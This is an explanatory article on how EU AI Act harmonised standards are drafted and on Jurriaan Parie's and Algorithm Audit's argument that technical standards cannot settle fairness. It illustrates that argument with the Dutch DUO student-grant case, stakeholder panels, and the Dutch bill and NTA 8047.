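# Jurriaan Parie on writing harmonised technical standards under the EU AI Act

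## How AI Act standards are written and where Parie takes part

Jurriaan Parie is a mathematician and data scientist who directs Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. Parie founded it with the philosopher Ariën Voogt, according to *Fair algorithms*, an article from SIDN, one of its funders. Parie previously worked in industry as an AI validator, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Ariën Voogt from Algorithm Audit*. Algorithm Audit also helps write the technical standards that are meant to detail the European Union's AI Act.

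The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes, such as recruitment or access to benefits, that the Act lists as risky for health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, roughly whoever develops such a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to standards. *AI in de zorg*, a presentation by van Dijk and Langeveld for the Dutch standards body NEN, describes the law as the "what" and standards as the "how".

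A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to detail the requirements of an EU law. Using one is voluntary. A provider can show by its own means that its system meets the AI Act, but it would have to do so without a standard to work from, so most providers will probably prefer the standard. The people who write it therefore have considerable influence over what compliance means in practice.

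### From request to draft

The Commission sent its request to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. It covers ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the Act before it goes on the market). Each subject corresponds to particular articles of the Act. *AI en standaarden* (Tadema, 2024) matches datasets to Article 10, for instance, and quality management mainly to Article 17. Willy Tadema advises the Dutch government on AI governance and works on these standards at NEN and at European level.

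CEN and CENELEC gave the job to JTC 21, a joint committee that they had set up in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Most of the work happens in five working groups:

- WG 1 is a strategic advisory group.
- WG 2 handles operational aspects, including risk and quality management.
- WG 3 handles engineering aspects, including datasets and the draft standard on bias.
- WG 4 handles foundational and societal aspects, including transparency and human oversight.
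- WG 5 handles cybersecurity.

According to Tadema's slides, JTC 21 prefers to adopt an existing international standard, then to adapt one, and writes a European standard only as a last option. The AI Act has often made it necessary to write a new one. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, has existed since 2023, but the European Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

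Within a working group, a project editor looks after the text and experts propose changes to it. The committee then holds ballots on the drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes one such round, held in June 2025, when the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) convened a task force to review two drafts and sent joint comments to WG 2. The working group dealt with these and many other comments in comment resolution meetings.

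Commission officials attend plenaries, working groups and task groups as "European Counsellors". They check that a text stays in line with the Act, but they do not draft. The Commission also reads a finished draft before it goes out for public enquiry.

### Votes, comments and citation

Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, has completed the remaining steps. JTC 21 took it up as a project in October 2024. The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025 and ran for twelve weeks. National standards bodies could vote and comment on the draft, while organisations with liaison or partner status could only comment. In the newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counted 17 such organisations in JTC 21, including ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

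According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft failed the enquiry vote both on the number of national members in favour and on a second count that weights each country by population. The enquiry also brought in 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and experts met in London for five days in March 2026 to discuss the answers still in dispute. The revised text passed a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Tadema, interviewed in *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have* (2026), said the whole effort involved nearly 400 experts and more than 4,000 comments, presumably including those from rounds before the enquiry.

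A draft standard that fails the enquiry vote goes back to the people who wrote it instead of being dropped. National bodies cast the votes, so an organisation that wants to change a draft has good reason to work on its own country's position as well as on the text in Brussels.

CEN and CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286 at the end of July. It was then a European standard with no special legal force, and the Commission still had to assess whether the text reflected the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it did not take effect as a harmonised standard until 14 October 2026, through an implementing decision in the EU's Official Journal.

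Under Article 40 of the Act, once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. But in the 2026 interview Tadema stressed that the provider must be able to trace each system's compliance to evidence, to a decision that someone actually made and to a person responsible for it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring the presumption.

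The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 addresses Article 17, on how a provider organises its quality management. A provider that follows it gains no presumption that its training data are sound or that it has dealt adequately with bias, since those questions fall under other articles and drafts that JTC 21 has yet to finish. Once the Commission cites a standard on bias, the tests that standard requires will ordinarily count as sufficient, and a regulator who thinks them too weak will have to show why.

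### How a small organisation gets in

Individual experts can join JTC 21 only by applying through their national standards body, which in the Netherlands is NEN. NEN's committee on AI and Big Data had four working groups by April 2026: an advisory group, one on AI in health care, one on ethics and fundamental rights, and one that wrote a Dutch agreement on profiling algorithms.

According to Tadema's 2024 slides, members of the NEN committee jointly decide the Dutch position on JTC 21's drafts before the Netherlands votes on them. They can also propose new standards, join JTC 21's working groups as experts and help write the texts there, and represent the Netherlands at plenary meetings. The slides list Algorithm Audit as a member of both the NEN committee and JTC 21.

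People who want less commitment can wait for the public enquiry. NEN, for example, invited readers to review a draft on computer vision and comment on its website until 11 May 2026. By that stage, however, the experts have already chosen the structure and main concepts, and each comment is one of perhaps a thousand. Experts in the working group can dispute a definition earlier, before other parts of the draft depend on it.

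That earlier access requires time and travel. The bias and dataset drafts alone took up a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar, ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, and that even those who do find it hard to influence the content. ETUC also pointed out that voting takes place through national bodies, and that it does not have 34 experts to place, one for each member of CEN and CENELEC. If a confederation of Europe's trade unions finds this difficult, a small Dutch foundation can hardly expect to cover more than its own national committee and a few working groups.

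StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme, fills some of the gap by paying European experts to take part in standards work. By the Commission's figures, it has distributed over €7 million among more than 900 experts, an average of roughly €8,000 each. Parie received a grant in the programme's second open call. In an undated StandICT.eu profile, *Jurriaan Parie*, Parie wrote that the funding made it possible to attend meetings of JTC 21's working groups 1 to 4 and NEN's committee meetings, and that "as a newcomer to the field of standardisation" Parie found them insightful. One of those four groups is responsible for the bias draft.

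The grant shows little more than that Parie had access to the meetings. No comment or amendment by Parie on any JTC 21 draft is publicly known, but ongoing standards projects are confidential, according to ETUC's newsletter, so even a major contribution might leave no public trace. In an interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Algorithm Audit said that it takes part in national and European working groups to argue for the protection of fundamental rights in technical standards, and that it wants stakeholder panels to be mandatory wherever someone assesses an AI system for bias. People outside the committees cannot tell whether Parie or Algorithm Audit has moved any draft towards these aims.

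The secrecy of the drafting process is hard to reconcile with the legal weight of the finished standards. In a case that Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know brought against the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue. That ruling concerned finished standards and does not require drafts to be disclosed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

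### The programme in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the standards, and then a second deadline of August 2025. EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard in place on 21 October 2026, when the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) was last updated. All the others were still in development, which can mean anything from a working group's draft to a text that has completed its enquiry. The table gives the last stage reported for each draft in ETUC's newsletter of February 2026 or NEN's presentation of April 2026, so some will have advanced since. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

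| Standard | Subject | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published July 2026, cited in the Official Journal October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
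| prEN 18283 | Bias | In drafting, due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In drafting, due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | System logging | In enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | In enquiry until 11 May 2026 |

NEN's timeline also lists standards on cybersecurity and on conformity assessment, both with an enquiry to pass through.

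Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and one stated reason was that the standards were missing. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and access to benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

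Even the later dates leave little time. EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the opening of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry opens after mid-December 2026 will miss the Annex III deadline. A text that passes its enquiry at the first attempt could go faster, but the bias draft was among the least advanced in February, and experts have more to disagree about on bias than on logging. If standards do not arrive in time, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to issue its own "common specifications".

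## Why Parie says a technical standard cannot settle what is fair

Parie and two colleagues, Samaa Mohammad and Ariën Voogt, explained Algorithm Audit's view of AI standards in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*, which took place before the EU adopted the AI Act. They answered jointly, so no answer can be credited to Parie alone.

The three called the work at ISO and CEN-CENELEC promising but added that "technical standards alone cannot fully address the normative dimension of AI". By "normative" they mean judgments about what is right or acceptable, although standards writers use the word to mean "binding".

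In their view, there is no simple way to tell differentiation from discrimination. Any algorithm that selects people treats them differently, so a difference in treatment does not by itself prove discrimination. Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a legally protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. To justify the rule, an organisation must show that it serves a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. A data scientist can measure the disadvantage, but not whether the aim justifies it. Algorithm Audit gave the example of proxy variables, which look neutral but are closely linked to a protected characteristic, as postcode can be to ethnicity. The three said it is unclear when an organisation may justifiably use them.

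When asked whether their audits ever find an algorithm "ok" to use, they answered that certification is impossible because nobody has established the criteria. That answer is now partly out of date, because providers of high-risk systems will have to pass a conformity assessment, and harmonised standards will supply criteria for it. It is more convincing as a claim about fairness, since a system could meet every requirement of a standard and still burden one group in a way most people would reject.

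Algorithm Audit wants mandatory stakeholder panels. These would be a stricter procedure than a vague standard would impose, because a provider that had measured bias carefully but consulted nobody would fail.

### What Article 10 and the draft standard require

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Paragraph 2(f), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to examine these data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate such biases. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out paragraph 3, which requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. James Davenport was then convenor of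 WG 3, the JTC 21 working group that is drafting the bias standard.

None of this sets a fairness measure or a threshold. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, note that the choice falls to providers, standardisation and ultimately the interpretation of EU non-discrimination law. A separate obstacle is that an auditor who wants to compare selection rates by ethnicity needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended that permission to deployers (the organisations that use the systems) and to other AI systems and models.

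The Commission's request to the standards bodies was also about procedure, asking for "procedures for detecting and addressing biases and potential for proxy discrimination" (quoted in Davis and Schmidt, 2025, *Standardised bias?*). Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act hands difficult normative questions to bodies with mainly technical expertise, and that the resulting standards could be too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems.

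JTC 21 began work on its bias draft, prEN 18283, in November 2024 as work item JT021036. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a working draft circulated in March 2026 for a five-week consultation, in which ETUC proposed more guidance on mitigating bias. The project page of the German standards body DIN, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists an English version dated November 2026 for order, which suggests that the draft has reached public enquiry or is close to it.

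According to DIN's summary, the document defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias in data and model design. The summary names no fairness measure or threshold, although the full text may. Two related documents suggest that the standard may leave that choice open. An ISO/IEC technical report on bias (2023) lists demographic parity, equalised odds, equality of opportunity and predictive equality side by side. JTC 21's draft on risk management, as summarised in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels. The draft thus already sets a binding procedure without fixing the outcome, but Algorithm Audit's proposal would also involve people outside the company in the decision.

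*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls the absence of specific metrics a critical gap that may let AI systems perpetuate existing biases, and sketches a framework for quantified fairness. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) lists "ambiguity in thresholds" among the open challenges for equality bodies, which enforce equality law. Two Dutch texts, a bill and the technical agreement NTA 8047, do specify a measure. Other critics would keep questions of fundamental rights out of standards altogether.

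### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch education agency DUO used to pay a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents, and it checked whether they had really moved out. Until 2023 it chose whom to check partly with an algorithm that scored students' risk by level of education, age and distance from the parental home. The algorithm was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background "high risk" as it was to label students of Dutch descent that way, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Algorithm Audit later examined the system with DUO. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* covers more than 250,000 students and describes a tool that detected the known disparity without using data on ethnicity.

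The AI Act does not cover algorithms whose rules people wrote by hand, such as DUO's. But a system that learned its rules from data would have the same statistical problem.

The explanatory memorandum to *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a Dutch bill by the members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, gives population figures for 2014. Of the 16,023 students in the two lowest levels of vocational education (mbo 1-2), 63.3% had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% of the 104,814 university students. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that DUO had checked 10% of these vocational students and 2% of the university students, picking at random within each level.

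| | Mbo 1-2 | University | Both levels | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-European background: students | 10,143 | 13,835 | 23,978 | |
| Non-European background: checks | 1,014 | 277 | 1,291 | 5.4% |
| Other students | 5,880 | 90,979 | 96,859 | |
| Other students: checks | 588 | 1,820 | 2,408 | 2.5% |

Demographic parity is a fairness measure that requires each group to be selected at the same rate. These checks fail it, because they select 5.4% of one group and 2.5% of the other. Conditional demographic parity requires equal rates only among people who share a further characteristic, in this case level of education. The checks meet this requirement, because vocational students have a 10% chance of being selected and university students a 2% chance, whatever their background.

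The gap between 5.4% and 2.5% comes entirely from where the students are enrolled. About 42% of students with a non-European background are in mbo 1-2, compared with 6% of the others. The average rate is therefore 0.42 × 10% + 0.58 × 2%, or about 5.4%, for the first group and 0.06 × 10% + 0.94 × 2%, or about 2.5%, for the second.

An auditor could report the same checks as a pass or a fail. Which report is right depends on a normative judgment about whether education is a legitimate reason to check some students more often. Grazioso and colleagues liken this judgment to objective justification in discrimination law, and warn that conditioning on a proxy variable can mask a disparity. In this case, education level was a proxy for migration background.

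Measures that compare errors instead of selection rates raise the same difficulty. Grazioso and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The developer answered that a given score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates, but no tool can then in general satisfy both measures, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

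DUO scored vocational students higher because it assumed they had less need to leave their parents' home, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). A spokesperson for the minister said the solid substantiation one could expect from the government was missing.

Random samples from 2014 and 2017 made it possible to test the assumption. According to Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, they showed no statistical link between misuse of the grant and a student's education level or age. The misuse rate was 3.6% in the 2014 sample and 3.8% in the 2017 sample, compared with 38.9% and 35.3% in the full control process. That process also included human steps, such as employees looking at whether someone lived in a student house, so the figures do not show how much of the tenfold difference the algorithm accounts for. Nor do they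 support the education criterion. The minister apologised in March 2024, and that November the government announced compensation of more than €61 million for over 10,000 students.

These findings complicate Algorithm Audit's argument. If education does not predict misuse, checking vocational students more often is not a suitable way to find it, and the evidence is enough to reject the justification without a panel. A standard could require organisations to test a criterion on a random sample before relying on it, and DUO's criterion would have failed that test.

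The argument is stronger where the sample does find a link. If misuse had run at 5% among vocational students and 3% among university students, better statistics would make those percentages more precise, but they would not settle whether the difference justifies checking vocational students five times as often, given who they are.

In its February newsletter, ETUC described JTC 21's draft as addressing bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. DIN's summary describes it as bias they did not want. DUO intended to score vocational students higher, but there is no sign that it intended to single out students with a migration background. One reader might call the ethnic disparity a clear case of unintended bias, while another might call it the by-product of a deliberate choice and therefore outside the draft's scope. If the final text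 allows the second reading, a provider could narrow its duties through how it writes its specification.

### How a panel would supply the judgment

Algorithm Audit has a working model of such panels. An independent commission studies an ethical question about a particular algorithm in one real case and gives a concrete answer. Algorithm Audit calls the published advice algoprudence, and others can learn from it, challenge it or reuse it. In a case like DUO's, a commission would presumably see the criteria, the measured disparities and the sample results, then advise whether education may be used as a criterion and on what conditions.

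In 2023 one of these commissions advised on the use of risk profiles to select welfare recipients for a renewed check (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination*). A controversial risk model that Rotterdam used until 2021 prompted the advice, according to Leiden University (2023). The model calculated a risk score from 315 variables, according to reporting on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not among them, but some of the variables could act as proxies for ethnicity. After an external audit the city tried to remove some of these proxies, but others remained. More than half of Rotterdam's residents are first- or second-generation migrants, so the choice of variables could affect many people.

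Leiden University says the advice contains concrete norms for avoiding unfair treatment in these re-examinations. In the European AI & Society Fund interview, Algorithm Audit said its risk-profiling advice in general sets requirements for how explainable a system must be and rules out particular variables. The commissions rejected SIM card type and postcode, for example, as proxies for ethnicity. A developer can act on such advice far more easily than on the wording of Article 10.

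The membership is less convincing. Algorithm Audit said in the interview that its commissions include people subjected to the algorithm, algorithm developers and representatives of civil society. The publication record lists five members of the welfare commission:

- Abderrahman El Aazani, a researcher at the ombudsman's office for Rotterdam-Rijnmond
- Francien Dechesne, an associate professor of law and digital technologies in Leiden
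- Maarten van Asten, an alderman in Tilburg responsible for finance and digitalisation
- Munish Ramlal, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam metropolitan region
- Oskar Gstrein, an assistant professor of governance and innovation in Groningen

Nobody on this list is included as a welfare recipient, a developer or a representative of a civil society organisation. Ombudsmen hear residents' complaints and may know their problems well, but they don't speak as recipients. Members may also have relevant experience that their job titles don't show. Still, the commission looks like a group of well-informed professionals, and Algorithm Audit argues for panels because it believes defining responsible AI should not be left to experts.

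The choice of members can determine what a commission concludes. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. A commission with several members who held that view would be unlikely to have stopped at setting norms for fair profiling.

### Who picks the panel, and how often

The interview leaves open who would appoint a mandatory panel. A provider that chose its own critics would be tempted to choose mild ones. If the auditor chose them, private auditors would regain much of the influence that Algorithm Audit wants to keep from them. Algorithm Audit also has a stake, since it organises such commissions and a mandatory rule would create demand for them. A standard could reduce the problem by reserving seats for affected people and requiring the panel to publish its members, reasons and dissents. The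 2023 welfare commission would not have met the first condition, judging by its published membership.

The legal effect of harmonised standards makes weak panels riskier. If the bias standard required a panel and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, a provider that held one would be closer to a presumption of conformity. A regulator who thought the panel was a formality would then have to prove it. It is also unclear whether a standard could require panels, because Article 10 does not mention them. The Commission would have to accept that consulting stakeholders is a way of examining data for bias and not a new duty. It has moved some way towards this. Davis and Schmidt report that, in a draft decision of January 2025, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights. But that concerns who advises the drafters, and giving welfare recipients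 a say over a particular system would go much further.

Panels will sometimes disagree on similar facts. For example, one might accept postcode in a model for planning home visits and another might reject it. Courts resolve such conflicts through appeal, while algoprudence has only public debate. That may be enough for voluntary advice, but it is poorly suited to a harmonised standard, which is supposed to let a provider sell the same system across the EU on the same terms. Companies could also look for the country with the most lenient panels. A favourable opinion would not protect a provider in court either, since judges make the final decision on whether a disadvantage is justified.

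A company that sells recruitment software to hundreds of employers could not convene a panel for each customer, and a single panel at the company might miss discrimination that arises when the software is combined with other products. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring systems assembled from several vendors' components. A CV reader may ignore protected characteristics, a ranking algorithm may be designed for demographic parity, and the employer may apply an American rule of thumb that compares selection rates. The combined system can discriminate even if each component looks compliant. This is a reason not to let each provider choose its own fairness measure, but a panel would also have to examine the assembled system, which no single vendor controls.

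Algorithm Audit's answer to the problem of scale is to let companies rely on advice that a commission has already given in a similar case. But the more fairness depends on context, the less safely a company can apply advice about welfare checks in Rotterdam to recruitment in Milan. Where advice does hold across contexts, JTC 21 could write it into the standard. For example, if panel after panel rejected SIM card type as a proxy for ethnicity, the standard could exclude it, and later providers would not need a panel to decide the question.

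## Two Dutch texts that fix a fairness measure

Two Dutch texts go further than the AI Act by specifying a fairness measure. One is a bill by the MPs Six Dijkstra and Kathmann on testing algorithms. The other is NTA 8047, a Dutch Technical Agreement, which is voluntary guidance that NEN publishes where no formal standard exists yet. Under both, public bodies should check for demographic parity, or equal selection rates. Neither is a harmonised standard, so following them brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. But they show how a rule can specify what to measure and leave others to judge the result.

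### Algorithms outside the AI Act

According to Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, the AI Act's exemption for hand-written rules also covers rules that analysts drew up after studying data. In August 2025, Dutch ministries completed an inventory of 357 algorithms, of which only 13 were high-risk AI systems. Another 247 were "impactful" algorithms, which directly affect citizens or influence how the government classifies groups of people. The ministries listed the remaining 97 for other reasons.

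In March 2026, public bodies had labelled 38 of the 1,392 algorithms in the national Algorithm Register as high-risk, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme). The Dutch data protection authority is concerned that this share is so low, apparently because organisations do not recognise high-risk systems. The real number may be larger, but many simple selection rules would still fall outside the Act.

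The two MPs also doubt that the Act's harmonised standards would help if the Netherlands borrowed them. The Act covers many kinds of AI, so its standards are not specific to any technology. The MPs write that the standards so far seem unsuited to deciding whether a difference in treatment is justified, suitable, necessary and proportionate. Algorithm Audit holds much the same view, but the bill is not independent support for it, because the MPs credit Algorithm Audit's advice and support for the bill's text and content. They also had informal discussions with staff of the data protection authority, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and Amnesty International.

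The MPs' explanatory memorandum cites two articles that Parie co-wrote. The first, with Remmits, Hekkelman and Kattenberg, appeared in *Tijdschrift voor Toezicht* in 2025 and gives practical guidance on the empirical supervision of profiling algorithms. The MPs cite it to show that tests can reveal whether a known proxy variable has a discriminatory effect. The second, with Meuwese and Voogt, appeared in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* in 2024 and is about algoprudence. The MPs cite it for the point that statistics make a decision harder to explain in ordinary language, but also in support of objective test methods for the whole government, so Parie's doubts about technical standards don't extend to measurement.

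### The bill's order of work

The bill went out for public consultation in late 2025 and was not law by mid-2026. *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026), an article by the Dutch research organisation TNO, states that there was still no specific legislation covering profiling algorithms outside the AI Act.

A public body would begin with a qualitative test of each characteristic it wants to use. There are six grounds for exclusion:

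- **Legal bar:** the characteristic is itself a protected ground, such as ethnicity, or the law forbids processing it, as it can with health.
- **Proxy:** the characteristic is closely linked to a protected one and has no objective justification.
- **No necessity:** nobody can give a substantive reason why it would predict a violation.
- **Subjectivity:** it records an official's impression, such as how well groomed a welfare recipient looked.
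- **Changeability:** it reflects a passing situation, such as the many hospitality workers who claimed unemployment benefit during the pandemic.
- **Unreliability:** the data are unclear, for example about whether a "violation" was a formal decision or an error that someone later corrected.

The body must explain why none of these grounds applies to the characteristics it keeps. It can draw on case law, regulators' guidance, research and the advice of ethics commissions. Algoprudence could be used here, but only as one source among several, and the bill does not require anyone to convene a panel. The MPs list vocational education as a known proxy for "race", so under the bill DUO would have had to justify its education criterion before checking any students.

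The quantitative test comes next and starts with a random sample, in which the body checks people without profiling them. Analysts then use a hypothesis test to see whether a characteristic is linked to violations, at 95% confidence and 80% power. At 95% confidence, they will wrongly find a link in about 5% of samples when none exists, and 80% power means they will detect a real link of a given size in 80% of samples.

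These figures determine how many people the body must check. Suppose 5% of vocational students and 3% of university students misuse a grant. By the usual formula, detecting that difference takes roughly 1,500 randomly chosen students from each group. A national agency could manage 3,000 checks, but a small municipality probably could not. Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study from Eindhoven University of Technology. Some found random samples hard to defend to inspectors, who see little point in checking people they expect to be innocent. Where violations are rare, the sample may also have to be larger than the organisation can handle.

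The MPs overstate what a positive result means. They write that it provides statistical evidence "with 95% certainty" that a characteristic is suitable. But the 95% describes how often the test avoids a false alarm, so a body that tests 20 useless characteristics should expect one to pass. A real link can also be too weak to justify using the characteristic.

The analysts must also measure the difference in treatment between protected groups, for single characteristics and for combinations. The bill would let them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, or use figures from Statistics Netherlands. They must measure the difference in the algorithm's selections, but measuring it in later human decisions is optional. That is a weakness because, according to Weerts, the manual selection for home visits at DUO picked students with a non-European migration background six times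 as often as others.

Finally, the body compares the number of violations found using the algorithm with the number found in the random sample. As a rule of thumb, about 10% of the cases that go forward should come from a source other than the algorithm. Ideally, the officials handling the cases do not know which ones these are.

The body weighs proportionality only after that. It must explain why random selection or another less discriminatory method would not suffice, and weigh the algorithm's effectiveness against the difference it causes. Catching more offenders is not enough to justify the algorithm. If the aim is, for instance, to encourage people to follow the rules, the body must check whether more people follow them. It publishes the outcome in the Algorithm Register, and an independent internal or external party checks the work before the algorithm goes into use. The data protection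 authority supervises and can impose fines.

### Does a fixed measure avoid a normative judgment?

Under the bill, there is reason to suspect indirect discrimination when a protected characteristic gives people a higher chance of being checked than the average under random selection. The MPs call this measure "(conditional) demographic parity". They claim that writing it into law would standardise research into unequal treatment and leave the normative judgment to the courts.

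The word in brackets already contains such a judgment. Under random selection, every student in the hypothetical DUO checks would have had a 3.1% chance of being checked. The 5.4% rate for students with a non-European background is therefore grounds for suspicion under the plain measure, but not under the conditional one.

The legal authority for the measure is also weaker than the MPs suggest. They say that the EU's Court of Justice has designated it the "gold standard", but they cite an academic article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Weerts says more cautiously that researchers generally think conditional measures come closest to the Court's test, provided the analyst sets them up correctly. This requires answering at least four questions, all of which Weerts calls contextual and normative, and the bill answers only some of them.

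| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which outcomes to compare? | The chance of selection; other measures are optional |
| Which protected characteristics? | The public body decides for each use |
| Which population to compare with? | Everyone under random selection, or a narrower group if the measure is conditional |
| How large a difference calls for action? | No threshold |

The choice of outcome matters because groups with equal selection rates can still have unequal error rates. All 14 of Weerts's interviewees look at both rates where they can. The choice of population matters just as much. To find out whether fraud checks on small firms discriminate by the owner's origin, Weerts would compare the selected firms with others in the same sector, not with the Dutch population as a whole.

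The public body is the first to make these choices and to weigh proportionality. The courts do not make most of them, because a judge becomes involved only if someone goes to court, and people often do not know that an algorithm selected them.

The MPs' claim is sound in the narrower sense that fixing a measure in law stops an organisation from running several and reporting the one on which its algorithm looks best. Under the bill, unequal selection rates oblige the body to justify the difference but do not make the algorithm unlawful. Used this way, the measure is compatible with Parie's position, because it shows where judgment is needed without replacing it. The idea that choosing the measure involves no judgment fits his position badly, as does the absence of the stakeholder panels that Algorithm Audit wants. The memorandum does not show which passages Algorithm Audit influenced, so neither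 point can be attributed to Parie.

### NTA 8047 and the dispute behind it

Thirty-five organisations, including the Tax Administration, the Ministry of the Interior, universities and civil society groups, worked on NTA 8047 for more than a year before NEN published it in the summer of 2026. Like the bill, it covers government algorithms that the AI Act does not. It describes a method for investigating indirect discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026). The Ministry of the Interior plans pilots to find out which organisations need to start using it.

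It is not clear whether Algorithm Audit took part. The working group belonged to NEN's committee on AI and Big Data, of which Algorithm Audit is a member. But in their accounts, TNO, Digital Government and the state commission do not name it as a participant.

The 65-page text is largely a checklist covering four areas. The first is the algorithm's purpose and context; a municipality, for example, has to define what the algorithm is for. The second is data and assumptions, including whether any variable is closely linked to gender or background. The third is testing and monitoring, and the fourth is transparency and accountability.

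Demographic parity is one of the minimum requirements. Cor Veenman, a TNO researcher, gave the example that if 10% of the population has a migration background, a similar share of the people the algorithm selects should have one. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or revise its approach. In the hypothetical student checks, students with a non-European background make up 20% of all students but 35% of those checked, so DUO would have had to do one or the other.

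Veenman did not say how large a deviation has to be to count as significant. Statistical significance alone would not work as the test because, as Weerts points out, even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant in a very large dataset. Weerts also rejects the American four-fifths rule, which compares one group's selection rate with 80% of another's, as irrelevant in the Netherlands. Veenman acknowledged that the text "does not act as a referee". The organisation itself remains responsible.

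The working group agreed on a great deal, but not on whether indirect distinction by "race" can ever be objectively justified. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the majority thought it could in theory. Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom (a digital rights group) and Controle Alt Delete (which campaigns against ethnic profiling) answered that no such justification exists in practice in government risk profiling. They wanted the text to focus on preventing the distinction and not to allow any justification for it.

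This dispute is good evidence for Parie's view. Both sides could accept the same measure and the same result, say 35% against 20%. The majority would then require the organisation to justify the difference, while the minority would require it to stop using the algorithm. More than a year of expert work produced a shared way to test algorithms, but it did not settle what an organisation must do about such a result.

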